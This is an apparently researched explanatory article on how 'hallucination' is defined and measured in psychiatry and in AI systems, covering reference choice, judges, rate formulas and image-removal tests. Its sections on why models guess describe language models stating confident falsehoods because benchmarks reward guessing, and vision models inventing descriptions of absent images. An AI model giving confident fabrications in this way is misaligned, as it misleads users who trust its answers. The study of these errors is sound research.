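# How hallucination is defined and tested in AI systems and in people, and how perceptual errors are told apart from factual ones

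## What hallucination means in psychiatry and in machine learning

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception-like experience with no corresponding stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room or seeing a dog where there is none. In machine learning, the word covers many kinds of false or unsupported AI output, such as a translation unrelated to the original sentence or a citation of an article that nobody wrote. The two meanings call for different checks, so anyone classifying an error needs to know which one applies.

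In psychiatry, whether something counts as a hallucination depends on what was present to the person's senses. In machine learning, it often depends on what is true, and the two criteria can easily give different results. A traveller who correctly reads an out-of-date timetable and repeats it makes a factual error, meaning a false claim about the world, whatever its cause. A traveller who misreads the same timetable makes a perceptual error, meaning an error about what the present input contains, even if the misreading happens to give the right departure time. For machines, "perceptual error" is a purely functional term. It applies to image, sound or text input and doesn't imply that the machine experiences any of them.

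### The clinical definition and its neighbours

The word "hallucination" may come from the Latin verb *allucinor*, which Cicero used for misleading or equivocating. For a time, physicians applied the word to complaints as different as double vision and premonitions. Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015), in *Hallucinations and related concepts*, credit the French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Dominique Esquirol (1772–1840) with bringing it into psychiatry. Esquirol wanted one term for all the senses, because "vision" suited only sight. He defined a person who hallucinates as someone thoroughly convinced of sensing something when nothing in the outside world has acted on the senses.

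Later writers often shortened this to "perception without an object" and wrongly credited Esquirol with the phrase. The short version changes his theory, because he held that the patient was convinced of perceiving but was not perceiving at all. In his account, memory and imagination supplied the material, and hallucination was a form of *délire*, then a general word for madness. Psychiatry's founding definition therefore put hallucination closer to false belief than to a sensory fault. Tamburini took the opposite view in 1881 and attributed all hallucinations to excitation of the brain centres that form images and other sensations. The question is still unsettled. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, sorts current explanations into those that start from disturbed sensory pathways, those that start from thoughts or mental images that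 the person misinterprets, and predictive accounts, which combine the two and hold that expectations get too much weight relative to sensory evidence.

Henri Ey, a twentieth-century French psychiatrist, set out three conditions that summarise the classical concept of hallucination: the experience has a sensory appearance, the person is convinced it is real, and no real object is present. Most neighbouring concepts fail to meet at least one of them.

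In an illusion, a person misperceives a real object, as when a dressing gown on a door looks for a moment like an intruder. *Visual Hallucinations in the Psychosis Spectrum* (Waters, Collerton and colleagues, 2014) likewise distinguishes visual illusions from hallucinations by the presence of an external stimulus. The stimulus elicits the illusion, but the person sees something other than what that stimulus normally produces.

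Psychiatrists have used the term "pseudohallucination" in two incompatible ways. Karl Jaspers used it for an experience that lacks the solidity and detail of a real perception and that the person locates inside the mind. Eugen Bleuler used it for a fully vivid experience that the person locates in the outside world but recognises as false. A patient who sees a sharp, solid cat on the carpet and knows there is no cat has a pseudohallucination by Bleuler's definition but not by Jaspers's. The fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, mentioned the term only under conversion disorder, and the fifth does not mention it.

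A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence, and it needs no sensory experience. Someone may be certain that the neighbours are poisoning the water even though it has never tasted odd. Physicians took a long time to separate delusion from the confusion that comes with fever. Engelhardt, Sudo and colleagues (2020), in *Neuropsychiatric symptoms in brain diseases*, trace the start of this separation to William Cullen, who in 1793 classed errors of judgement that accompany fever or coma separately from insanity.

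Confabulation is a memory error. In the clinic, it means a false account that someone gives without intending to deceive, typically because their memory is failing, as in dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome (a severe memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking). A patient who has spent the morning in a hospital bed but describes a trip to the market is filling a gap in memory, not seeing a market.

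These distinctions are less clear in clinical practice. Dolcini points out that patients who sometimes see things that are not there may at other times misperceive real things, and that particular features of a scene can trigger hallucinations. Pareidolia, which is seeing faces or animals in things like curtains or clouds, counts as an illusion because the curtain or cloud is real, but the experience is close to a hallucination.

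### What an observer can check

An observer can directly check only one of Ey's conditions, the absence of an object, by looking at the carpet, playing back a recording of the room, or asking whether anyone else heard the voice. Sensory appearance has to be judged from the patient's report, because only the patient can tell whether the voice sounded like a voice or was more like a loud thought. Jaspers's distinction depends on that difference.

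Conviction lies somewhere in between, because people act on what they take to be real. Waters and colleagues report that most people with visual hallucinations in psychosis respond directly to the vision, by moving towards it, hitting at it or backing away. Such behaviour is decent evidence of conviction, but its absence proves little, since a frightened person may sit still.

Conviction is also the condition that fits the cases worst. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost sight see patterns, faces or figures, often in colour, and generally do not believe they are real. Ey's second condition, conviction, would exclude these experiences, yet clinicians call them hallucinations and use them to diagnose the syndrome. As early as 1799, Nicolai published an account of his own visions, which he had recognised as unreal throughout.

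German Berrios, a historian of psychiatry, dealt with the problem in 1995 by redefining hallucinations as "verbal reports of sensory experiences with or without insight" for which there is no relevant stimulus. This definition drops the requirement of conviction, makes the term "pseudohallucination" largely unnecessary, and has clinicians classify the report itself. It is the easiest of the definitions to apply, but it excludes hallucinations in people who cannot speak and includes false claims of hearing voices. Read literally, it would even cover a chatbot that outputs a sentence about hearing voices, which Berrios presumably did not intend.

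### How the word entered machine learning

Computer scientists have coined the term "hallucination" more than once. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, traces two lines of use, one in text processing and one in image processing. The use in text processing goes back at least to Tait's 1982 Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*. It described a program that relied on many predictions about what texts on a given topic are likely to contain. Discussing an earlier system called FRUMP, Tait complained of a "hallucination of matches", in which the program matched a text to its predictions regardless of the words on the page. Tait thought it would probably be better for a program in that position to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text, which researchers now call abstention.

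In image processing, the word was neutral or even favourable. Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, as a step towards cleaning up real fingerprints. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it in 1999 for an algorithm that sharpened blurred pictures of faces by adding plausible pixels. Both systems were meant to add what the input lacked.

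The negative sense became established through machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". A bilingual reader can check for this by comparing the two texts, without knowing whether the translated sentence is true.

Research on summarisation also judged output against the source document, but counted much smaller departures as hallucinations. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if the document did not support every part of it. For each of 500 BBC articles, three annotators marked the unsupported parts of four machine-written one-sentence summaries and the journalist's own. Intrinsic hallucinations, as they called them, misuse material from the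 document. For example, an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London named Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival, and one system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". Extrinsic hallucinations add material that the document does not contain. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations of at least one kind, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. The definition has remained useful, but the rates are weak evidence about current models because the systems tested were small neural networks from 2017 to 2020.

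Under this definition, even a true statement is a hallucination if it is absent from the source article. For example, one system correctly added that the London election was in 2016, which the article did not mention. Much of what the journalists wrote also counts as hallucination, since their summaries often included true background. Maynez and colleagues accepted this and argued that such additions are fine when they are true.

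In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the most inclusive definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. They explain the term by analogy with psychiatry, since a hallucination feels like a real perception and hallucinated text reads as if it had a real basis, which makes both hard to recognize. The analogy is limited because a clinical hallucination usually deceives the person having it, while hallucinated text deceives the reader.

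When chatbots arrived, people mostly asked them questions without supplying a document, so hallucination came to be judged against facts about the world instead of a source text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes *Merriam-Webster*'s 2023 definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". It also mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that contained invented court cases. The lawyers' request gave the system nothing to misread in the way that a translation system misreads a sentence.

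Older senses of "hallucination" remained in use alongside the new one. In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 papers on hallucination in natural language processing and found that only 44 defined the term. They counted 31 different frameworks for it. Of the 103 papers, 87 set out to measure hallucination, so at least 43 did so without defining it.

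### What each kind of model does with its input

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Engineers train the model on a large body of writing, adjusting its numerical parameters so that likely continuations receive high probability. Those parameters store whatever the model has retained about the world. The basic procedure does not check whether a continuation is true, although developers can add a search tool or put documents into the text that the model continues.

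A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision encoder first turns the image into lists of numbers. A connection module then converts those numbers into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer token by token. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026), a study of AI-assisted editing of virtual scenes, describes a scheme that assigns errors to these parts. The encoder may work at too low a resolution to register a small object. The connection module may pass on too few tokens to carry the detail. The language model may give too little weight to the image data and write what usually appears in such pictures. Faulty training data can cause errors in any of the three parts. All of these faults can produce the same wrong answer, such as a mention of a fork that is not on the table, so the answer alone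 may not show where the error arose.

A speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper extracts acoustic features from a recording and generates the most probable sequence of text tokens, given those features and the patterns it learned in training. When the signal is weak or absent, the output depends mostly on those patterns and can contain words that nobody spoke.

All three can therefore misread an input. A text-only model can misread a contract that a user pastes in, just as a vision-language model can misread a photograph. Whether the input contains the answer depends on the task. A transcript can be checked against the recording, and an image description against the picture. When a user asks a language model for the year of a treaty and supplies nothing else, the answer has to come from the model's parameters. The word "hallucination" fits this case worst, and most objections to the word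 concern it.

### The dispute over the word

Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo of Aarhus University argued in 2023 that "hallucination" is an imprecise and potentially stigmatizing metaphor for AI errors. The Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* gives their alternatives as "non sequitur", for an answer that does not follow from what came before, and "hasty generalization", for a conclusion drawn from too few cases. The worry about stigma is reasonable, since the word names a symptom that many people live with. The replacements are less convincing because both name faults of reasoning, and an invented court case is not obviously either of them.

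Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that "hallucination" is imprecise because language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality, and the word suggests a conscious perceiver. They proposed "confabulation" instead, meaning producing incorrect details without recognizing that they are incorrect, but conceded that fewer people understand the word. An essay in Undark (2023) made a similar case and offered "confabulation" as the better psychiatric term, though its title used "bullshitting" instead, which implies indifference to truth.

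"Confabulation" is also an imperfect term for AI errors. Smith and colleagues list as an advantage that it implies no consciousness or subjective experience, but patients who confabulate are conscious and typically believe what they say. The term does accurately describe filling a gap with something plausible. Applying it to AI means dropping the implications of failing memory and sincere belief, much as applying "hallucination" means dropping the implication of sensory experience.

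de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, split the vocabulary by type of system. They prefer "confabulation" for text models and keep "hallucination" for speech recognisers, because a recogniser does transform a signal and can produce words that the signal does not contain. The analogy, they stress, concerns function and behaviour only. Whisper errs more when there is no speech or when speakers articulate poorly, and in people the odds of auditory hallucinations rise by a factor of 1.02 with each decibel of hearing loss. The mechanisms behind these facts are quite different. They also set one class of error apart: a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is misinformed, and on their usage it is not confabulating.

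Separating perceptual from factual errors by type of system works less well when a text model is given a document. A model that misreports the third clause of a contract has made an error about its input, functionally like a speech recogniser that mistranscribes a recording. The task seems a better guide than the type of system for telling the two kinds of error apart.

Others keep "hallucination" as a general term and divide it into types. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident wrong answers, so "I don't know" never counts. They then test whether rewording the question or changing the settings brings out the right answer. If some version does, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. Their example of a semantic illusion is the question of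 how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. De Boer and colleagues use the same question but call the answer "two" a confabulation.

In a third usage, described in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, Farquhar and colleagues apply "confabulation" to outputs that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. This definition and the one Kim and colleagues use can classify the same error differently, so the term is clear only when its source is named. If a model gives the same wrong date for a battle every time, however the question is asked, Kim and colleagues would call the error a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not. If the model gives the right date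 on some runs and a wrong one on others, the wrong answers can count as confabulations for Farquhar and colleagues, while Kim and colleagues would call them semantic illusions.

Practitioners do not show much interest in replacing the term "hallucination". In a survey of 171 researchers, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 54% preferred it or had no alternative. Among the remaining answers, 40% named "fabrication", which is fewer than one in five of all respondents, but Kim and colleagues cite the 40% as if it described the whole sample. Keeping "hallucination" as a loose general term probably does little harm if writers also specify the kind of error and the reference (a document, an image, a database or the world) that the claim failed to match.

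### Five places an error can arise

Sorting errors by where they arise is more useful than sorting them by label. The same false sentence can come from any of five places: the reading of the input, stored knowledge, the tracking of sources, belief, or the manner of answering.

Perceptual errors are errors in reading the input. De Boer and colleagues note that people who hear voices are more likely than others to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. In machine learning, *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested several vision-language models on X-ray, CT and MRI images and recorded hallucinations in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments, nearly all of them findings that the image did not show. Gemini 2.0, now an old model, had the lowest rate, 52%, and Perplexity AI had the highest, 83%. Adding a line or two of clinical context, with the image unchanged, lowered the overall rate from 81% to 67%.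 So at least some of the errors probably came from how the language model used the image, and the image encoder may not have missed anything.

In a gap-filling error, a person or language model produces specific content in place of knowledge that is missing or was not retrieved, and presents it as fact. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who cannot recall yesterday may give a detailed but false account of that day. A language model that lacks a suitable reference may output an author, title and year for an article that does not exist.

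Content can also be accurate but attributed to the wrong source, which is a source error. In the most widely accepted cognitive account of hearing voices, according to Dolcini, people attribute their own inner speech to someone else. Studies have detected activity in the speech muscles while people hear voices, and occupying those muscles tends to suppress the voices. If this account is right, a textbook hallucination is fundamentally a source error. The machine counterpart is the summary that added "2016" to the London election. The year was right, but it came from the model's training, and the summary presented it as part of the article.

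A false belief is a stable false representation that persists when a question is reworded and shapes other answers or actions. Waters and colleagues describe patients who take a vision of a religious figure as a sign that they must act and as evidence for beliefs they already hold. Showing these patients that the room is empty may not remove the belief. The closest machine equivalent is the misinformed model described by de Boer and colleagues, which has absorbed a falsehood from its training data. To count as a false belief, the falsehood must affect related answers, not just be repeated. If a model outputs the wrong inventor's name in reply to one question, then relies on the same name when asked about the patent or the inventor's nationality, it has something that works like a belief, whether or not it has a mind.

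The last place the fault can lie is in the manner of answering, either in the decision to answer at all or in a habit of answering one way. A student who has no idea of a date writes one down anyway, because a guess might earn a mark and a blank earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models produce plausible falsehoods for the same reason, since most benchmarks reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and developers optimise models to score well on them. The student and the model may both lack the knowledge, but that alone would not have produced a false statement, because under a different marking scheme they could have answered "I don't know".

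## Choosing the standard of truth and counting the errors

Before tracing an error to one of these five places, researchers have to show that it is an error, and that depends on the reference used to check it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A language model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

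### Fixing the reference

Liu and colleagues' definition requires a tester to specify several things before scoring, including the reference world model, which determines what counts as true. Formally, it is a triple W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, earlier dialogue, logs), and R is the set of rules specifying which states are compatible with which histories. In chess, a state is a position on the board, a history is the list of moves so far, and the rules exclude positions that those moves could not produce. A news article, a database or a web page can also serve as the reference.

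The view function V specifies the part of that world available to the model for a given input. A model that summarises an article has the whole article, while a model that answers a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize without a search tool has none of the official records. The conflict policy P determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. The tester then splits the output into claims, and a truth function T labels each one true, false or unknown, given the world, the policy and the input. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

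If the passage about Holmes is the reference and overrides everything else, the answer that Holmes is fictional and has no real address is a hallucination. The claim that he has no real address is false, and the claim that he is fictional is unknown because the passage does not mention it. If the real world is the reference and overrides the passage, both claims are true and the answer is acceptable. The verdicts are reversed for the answer "221B Baker Street". Neither reference is correct for every task, since a teacher who sets a reading test needs the passage and a historian listing real Londoners needs the real world.

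The label "unknown" causes more problems than Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Maynez and colleagues counted the "2016" that one summary added to the London election story as a hallucination. Under the newer definition, a claim that the reference does not settle is unknown and does not count as a hallucination. A tester who wants the older verdict has to add a rule that the article is a complete account of events, as Liu and colleagues do in their own summarisation example, and the correct date is then labelled "false". In another of their examples, a model asserts that Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. They label that claim unknown, although the retrieved document offers no basis for it.

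The reference can also be wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of virology questions, though the virology sample was small. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

### Whether a false claim shows a faulty world model

Liu and colleagues go beyond a scoring rule and argue that hallucination is inaccurate world modelling, meaning that the model's internal picture of the world is wrong and the user can see this in the output. They distinguish it from planning errors, in which the picture is right but the action is poor, and from incentive errors, in which training has pushed the model towards confident answers even though it may represent its own uncertainty.

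Their definition cannot make that last distinction, because it depends only on whether a claim is false. Suppose two models both give 3 July as the birthday of someone born in October. The first has stored the wrong date, and the second has stored no date and guesses. Only the first model hallucinates according to the thesis, but both do according to the definition. Liu and colleagues nearly concede this when they discuss chess, where they accept that a model with a very good internal picture of the board could still hallucinate if it claims too much from partial information.

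The same problem affects their example of a web agent, a model that operates a browser. A user asks it to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are one to confirm the payment and one to cancel. The agent tries to click a submit button anyway. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an incorrect belief about the page. But the agent could have made the same false claim either by misreading the page or by processing it correctly and then producing the name that such buttons usually have.

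The view function helps narrow down the causes of a false claim. The model cannot have misread a fact that was outside its view, as in the Nobel Prize question. If the fact was in view, misreading is possible but unproven. So the definition works well for detecting false claims, even if a tester sets aside the thesis about what causes them.

### Splitting text into claims and checking the judge

A short answer such as a date is a single claim. Longer text first has to be split into claims that a grader can check one by one, often by a second language model that rewrites the text as a list. Liu and colleagues give the example of an output stating that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels exploring alienation and surrealism. They split it into the claim that Murakami won, which is false (Jon Fosse did), and the claim that he writes such novels, which is true. The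 error rate is 50% if graders count claims and 100% if they count responses. Splitting the second claim into one about alienation and one about surrealism would lower the claim-level rate to a third, even though the text is the same. Padding an answer with obvious truths also lowers that rate.

Counting wrong claims can rank models differently from counting responses that contain an error. OpenAI reported that, on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled, its older model o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong and made at least one major error in 22.0% of its responses. GPT-4o got slightly more claims wrong, at 12.9%, but made major errors in slightly fewer responses, at 20.6%.

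Splitting can also remove hedges. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" is a weaker claim than "The bridge opened in 1932", and Liu and colleagues want the splitter to preserve the difference. Their definition excludes a vague "probably" but counts "70% likely" as something a tester can check. One bridge cannot refute a 70% estimate, so a tester would need to collect many claims rated 70% likely and see whether about 70% of them are true.

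The labels come from a judge, which is now often another language model. To validate the judge, the tester should have people grade a random sample without seeing its labels, then compare the two sets label by label. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still mislabel nearly all the hedged ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5.

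Their instructions to the judge show how hard it is to keep labels consistent. One example accepts "100.2 million" where the answer key has "100 million", while another grades "28.1 million" as only partially correct where the key has 28. The instructions also mark a software version given as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" as incorrect, while calling it "correct but incomplete". Ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical scores, which is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable but little evidence that the labels are right.

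A judge's mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a judge catches every wrong answer but also marks 5% of the correct ones as wrong. A model that errs on 30% of questions will appear to err on 33.5%, which is tolerable, but one that errs on 2% will appear to err on almost 7%.

### Four rates from the same answers

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly, 25 wrongly with confidence and 5 wrongly with a hedge, and declines the other 10. Any of the following figures could be reported as its "hallucination rate".

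| Errors counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers (25) | All questions (100) | 25% |
| All wrong answers (30) | All questions (100) | 30% |
| All wrong answers (30) | Questions answered (90) | 33% |
| Confident wrong answers (25) | Questions not answered correctly (40) | 62.5% |

The 25% figure fits the definition used by Kim and colleagues, who call only confident errors hallucinations. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers out of all questions, which gives 30%, and separately reports the error rate among answered questions, which gives 33%. It also reports coverage, the share of questions answered, which is 90% here. Readers need coverage to interpret a low error rate, because the model may have answered very few questions.

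The 62.5% comes from Jackson and colleagues' formula, i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not give the right answer. The five hedged errors count as abstentions if they are phrased as "I don't know, but it could be X", because the judge is instructed to mark such replies as not attempted. If they are hedged more mildly, as in "I think it was X", they would probably count as incorrect answers, and the rate would be 75%.

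This last formula is easy to misread. A model with 79 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 11 abstentions has a rate of 48%. A model with 10 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 80 abstentions has a rate of 11%, although it gave as many wrong answers and far fewer correct ones.

Abstention also strongly affects the simpler rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests how accurately models describe entities in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. But Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. Llama is the better choice where a wrong answer does harm. However, declining often makes a model less useful, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current, declined about half of the questions.

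One definition does not depend on whether the answer is true. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a hallucination whenever a model answers a question it should have declined. In one of its tests, the prompt supplied no supporting evidence for any of the 100 questions, so abstention was the only acceptable response and even a true answer counted as a hallucination.

### Why models guess

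Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The judging task uses an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and the language model performs it by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that

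error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at that threshold.

Birthdays illustrate the formula. A person's name gives no clue to the date, so when a birthday is absent from the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, and it misjudges about half the time. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also small, the bound is close to 1, and nearly every such birthday the model generates will be wrong. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

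None of this proves that every language model must hallucinate. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, though it also fails to imitate its training text.

The second stage, post-training, is meant to turn this imitator into a useful assistant. The argument here is that models guess for the same reason as the student who earns nothing for a blank. With one point for a right answer and none otherwise, the model in the example scores 60. If it also guessed on the 10 questions it declined, and one guess in five was right, it would score 62. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports the same lack of credit in four older benchmarks. It adds that the problem gets worse when developers also train on such a test, because the model is then rewarded only for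 responses that contain the right answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the example model scores 60 − 30 = 30. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the model scores 60 − 90 = −30, which is lower than the 0 it would get by declining every question. To do better, the model would have to abstain more often as the target rises.

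Liu and colleagues reply that calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy, does not fix a faulty world model. A web agent that misses a button may correctly report that it is unsure how to proceed and still fail the task. This is true but a weak objection, because Kalai and colleagues set out to explain why models state falsehoods confidently, which is a different problem from ignorance.

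A more serious doubt is whether changing the marking scheme changes the behaviour. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting still gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get fully right. An instruction at test time evidently does little to change behaviour learned in training. That fits the incentive account, but it does not show that the benchmarks caused the behaviour.

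### How laboratories and benchmarks scored hallucination in late 2026

AA-Omniscience already penalises guessing. Its main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right (a confidence target of 0.5). When Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question. The highest accuracy was 39%. Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy on a revised version of the benchmark, at 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page.

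Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates on that page, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, is next at 8%. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, another apparently tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first at 1%. Models of that size can store few facts, so they most likely achieve these rates by declining to answer nearly every question they would get wrong, and the rates don't measure how much they know.

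Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, scores perceptual and factual errors separately. "Input hallucination" covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Other AI models test for it in about 4,100 investigations. The score, which has a maximum of 10, reflects rate or severity, so it can't be converted into a percentage of wrong answers. For factual hallucinations, Anthropic uses the public AA-Omniscience questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

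Mythos 5.1 did significantly better than earlier Claude models on input hallucination. Its factual score, 0.57, was about the same as that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, because it abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A single rate combining input and factual errors would have hidden the difference between these two results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It counts how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the absolute rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Because the set consists of conversations in which older models failed, a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but in different places, could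 look like an improvement.

Published rates can also change without any visible change in definition. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. With the new figures, Sol's rate was nearly five times Astra's, up from about three times.

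### What clinical scales count

Clinicians have much less to check answers against. They are rarely present when a patient hears a voice, so they mostly use interviews and questionnaires to count what people report, which is consistent with Berrios's definition.

The Launay–Slade Hallucination Scale (1981) is a questionnaire about proneness to hallucination, used with both patients and the general public. The original has 12 true-or-false statements, and later versions use graded answers. Some statements describe hallucinations outright, such as hearing a voice and then finding nobody there, while others describe vivid daydreams or intrusive thoughts. The total is a reasonable measure of proneness but a poor count of hallucinations, because it adds both kinds of statement together. Someone with a lively imagination can therefore outscore someone who hears a single voice every day.

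The Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS), published in 1999, are for people who already report symptoms. An interviewer rates 11 features of the person's voices from 0 to 4, including how often they occur, how loud they are, where they seem to come from, how much distress they cause and how much the person can control them. Six other items cover delusions. A lower total does not necessarily mean fewer hallucinations, because the total also falls if treatment makes the voices less distressing but no less frequent.

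Both instruments are fairly reliable in the statistical sense. People tend to get similar Launay–Slade scores when they retake the questionnaire, and trained interviewers who rate the same PSYRATS interview generally agree closely. But those interviewers have heard the same account, so their agreement doesn't show that it is accurate. A patient may hide that they hear voices for fear of being sent to hospital. Someone else may tick "true" on the questionnaire because of a neighbour's radio or a dream while half asleep, a mistake that a follow-up interview is more likely to reveal.

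Neither scale yields an error rate like those for machines. PSYRATS records how often voices occur, but not how often the person correctly heard nothing. To count those occasions, an experimenter has to control what is present and ask the person about it on every trial.

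## Testing with the input removed or replaced

Testers can control what is present most directly by presenting nothing. If a model describes a photograph that nobody attached, or a listener reports a song in plain noise, the content must have come from somewhere other than the input. It is also easy to agree on the correct response. A silent recording should produce an empty transcript, and a model asked about a missing picture should say that it is missing.

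An experimenter can also ask the same question with and without the input, such as an image, and check whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the image. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the image when it had one, since the image and the wording of the question may point to the same answer.

### Four conditions for images

Experimenters testing vision-language models can ask a question about an image but send no image, a blank image, an unrelated image (a street scene with a question about a chest X-ray) or the wrong image of the right kind (another patient's chest X-ray).

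Sending no image shows whether the wording alone is enough to produce an answer. A refusal is weak evidence that the model checks pictures, because it may only have detected that the message had no attachment. A blank image rules out that explanation, since image data do arrive, but a crude brightness check is enough to catch a black rectangle. An unrelated image has normal brightness and detail, so the model has to recognize at least that it is the wrong kind of picture, though it can do so without reading the details. Another patient's X-ray is the right kind of picture, so the model has to compare its details with the question to detect the mismatch.

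A model that succeeds in one condition may still fail in the others. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decline questions about blank images. It stopped inventing answers about blank images, but when given a wrong image of either kind, it treated the image as valid in 92% of cases.

Replies are hardest to score when the original image is replaced with another of the same kind, such as a different X-ray. The substitute X-ray may happen to show what the question asks about, although an audit of 3,000 such training pairs found only two cases where this plausibly happened. Two human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to substitute images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

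### Answering with no image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 open-ended visual questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached and no acknowledgement that one was missing. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

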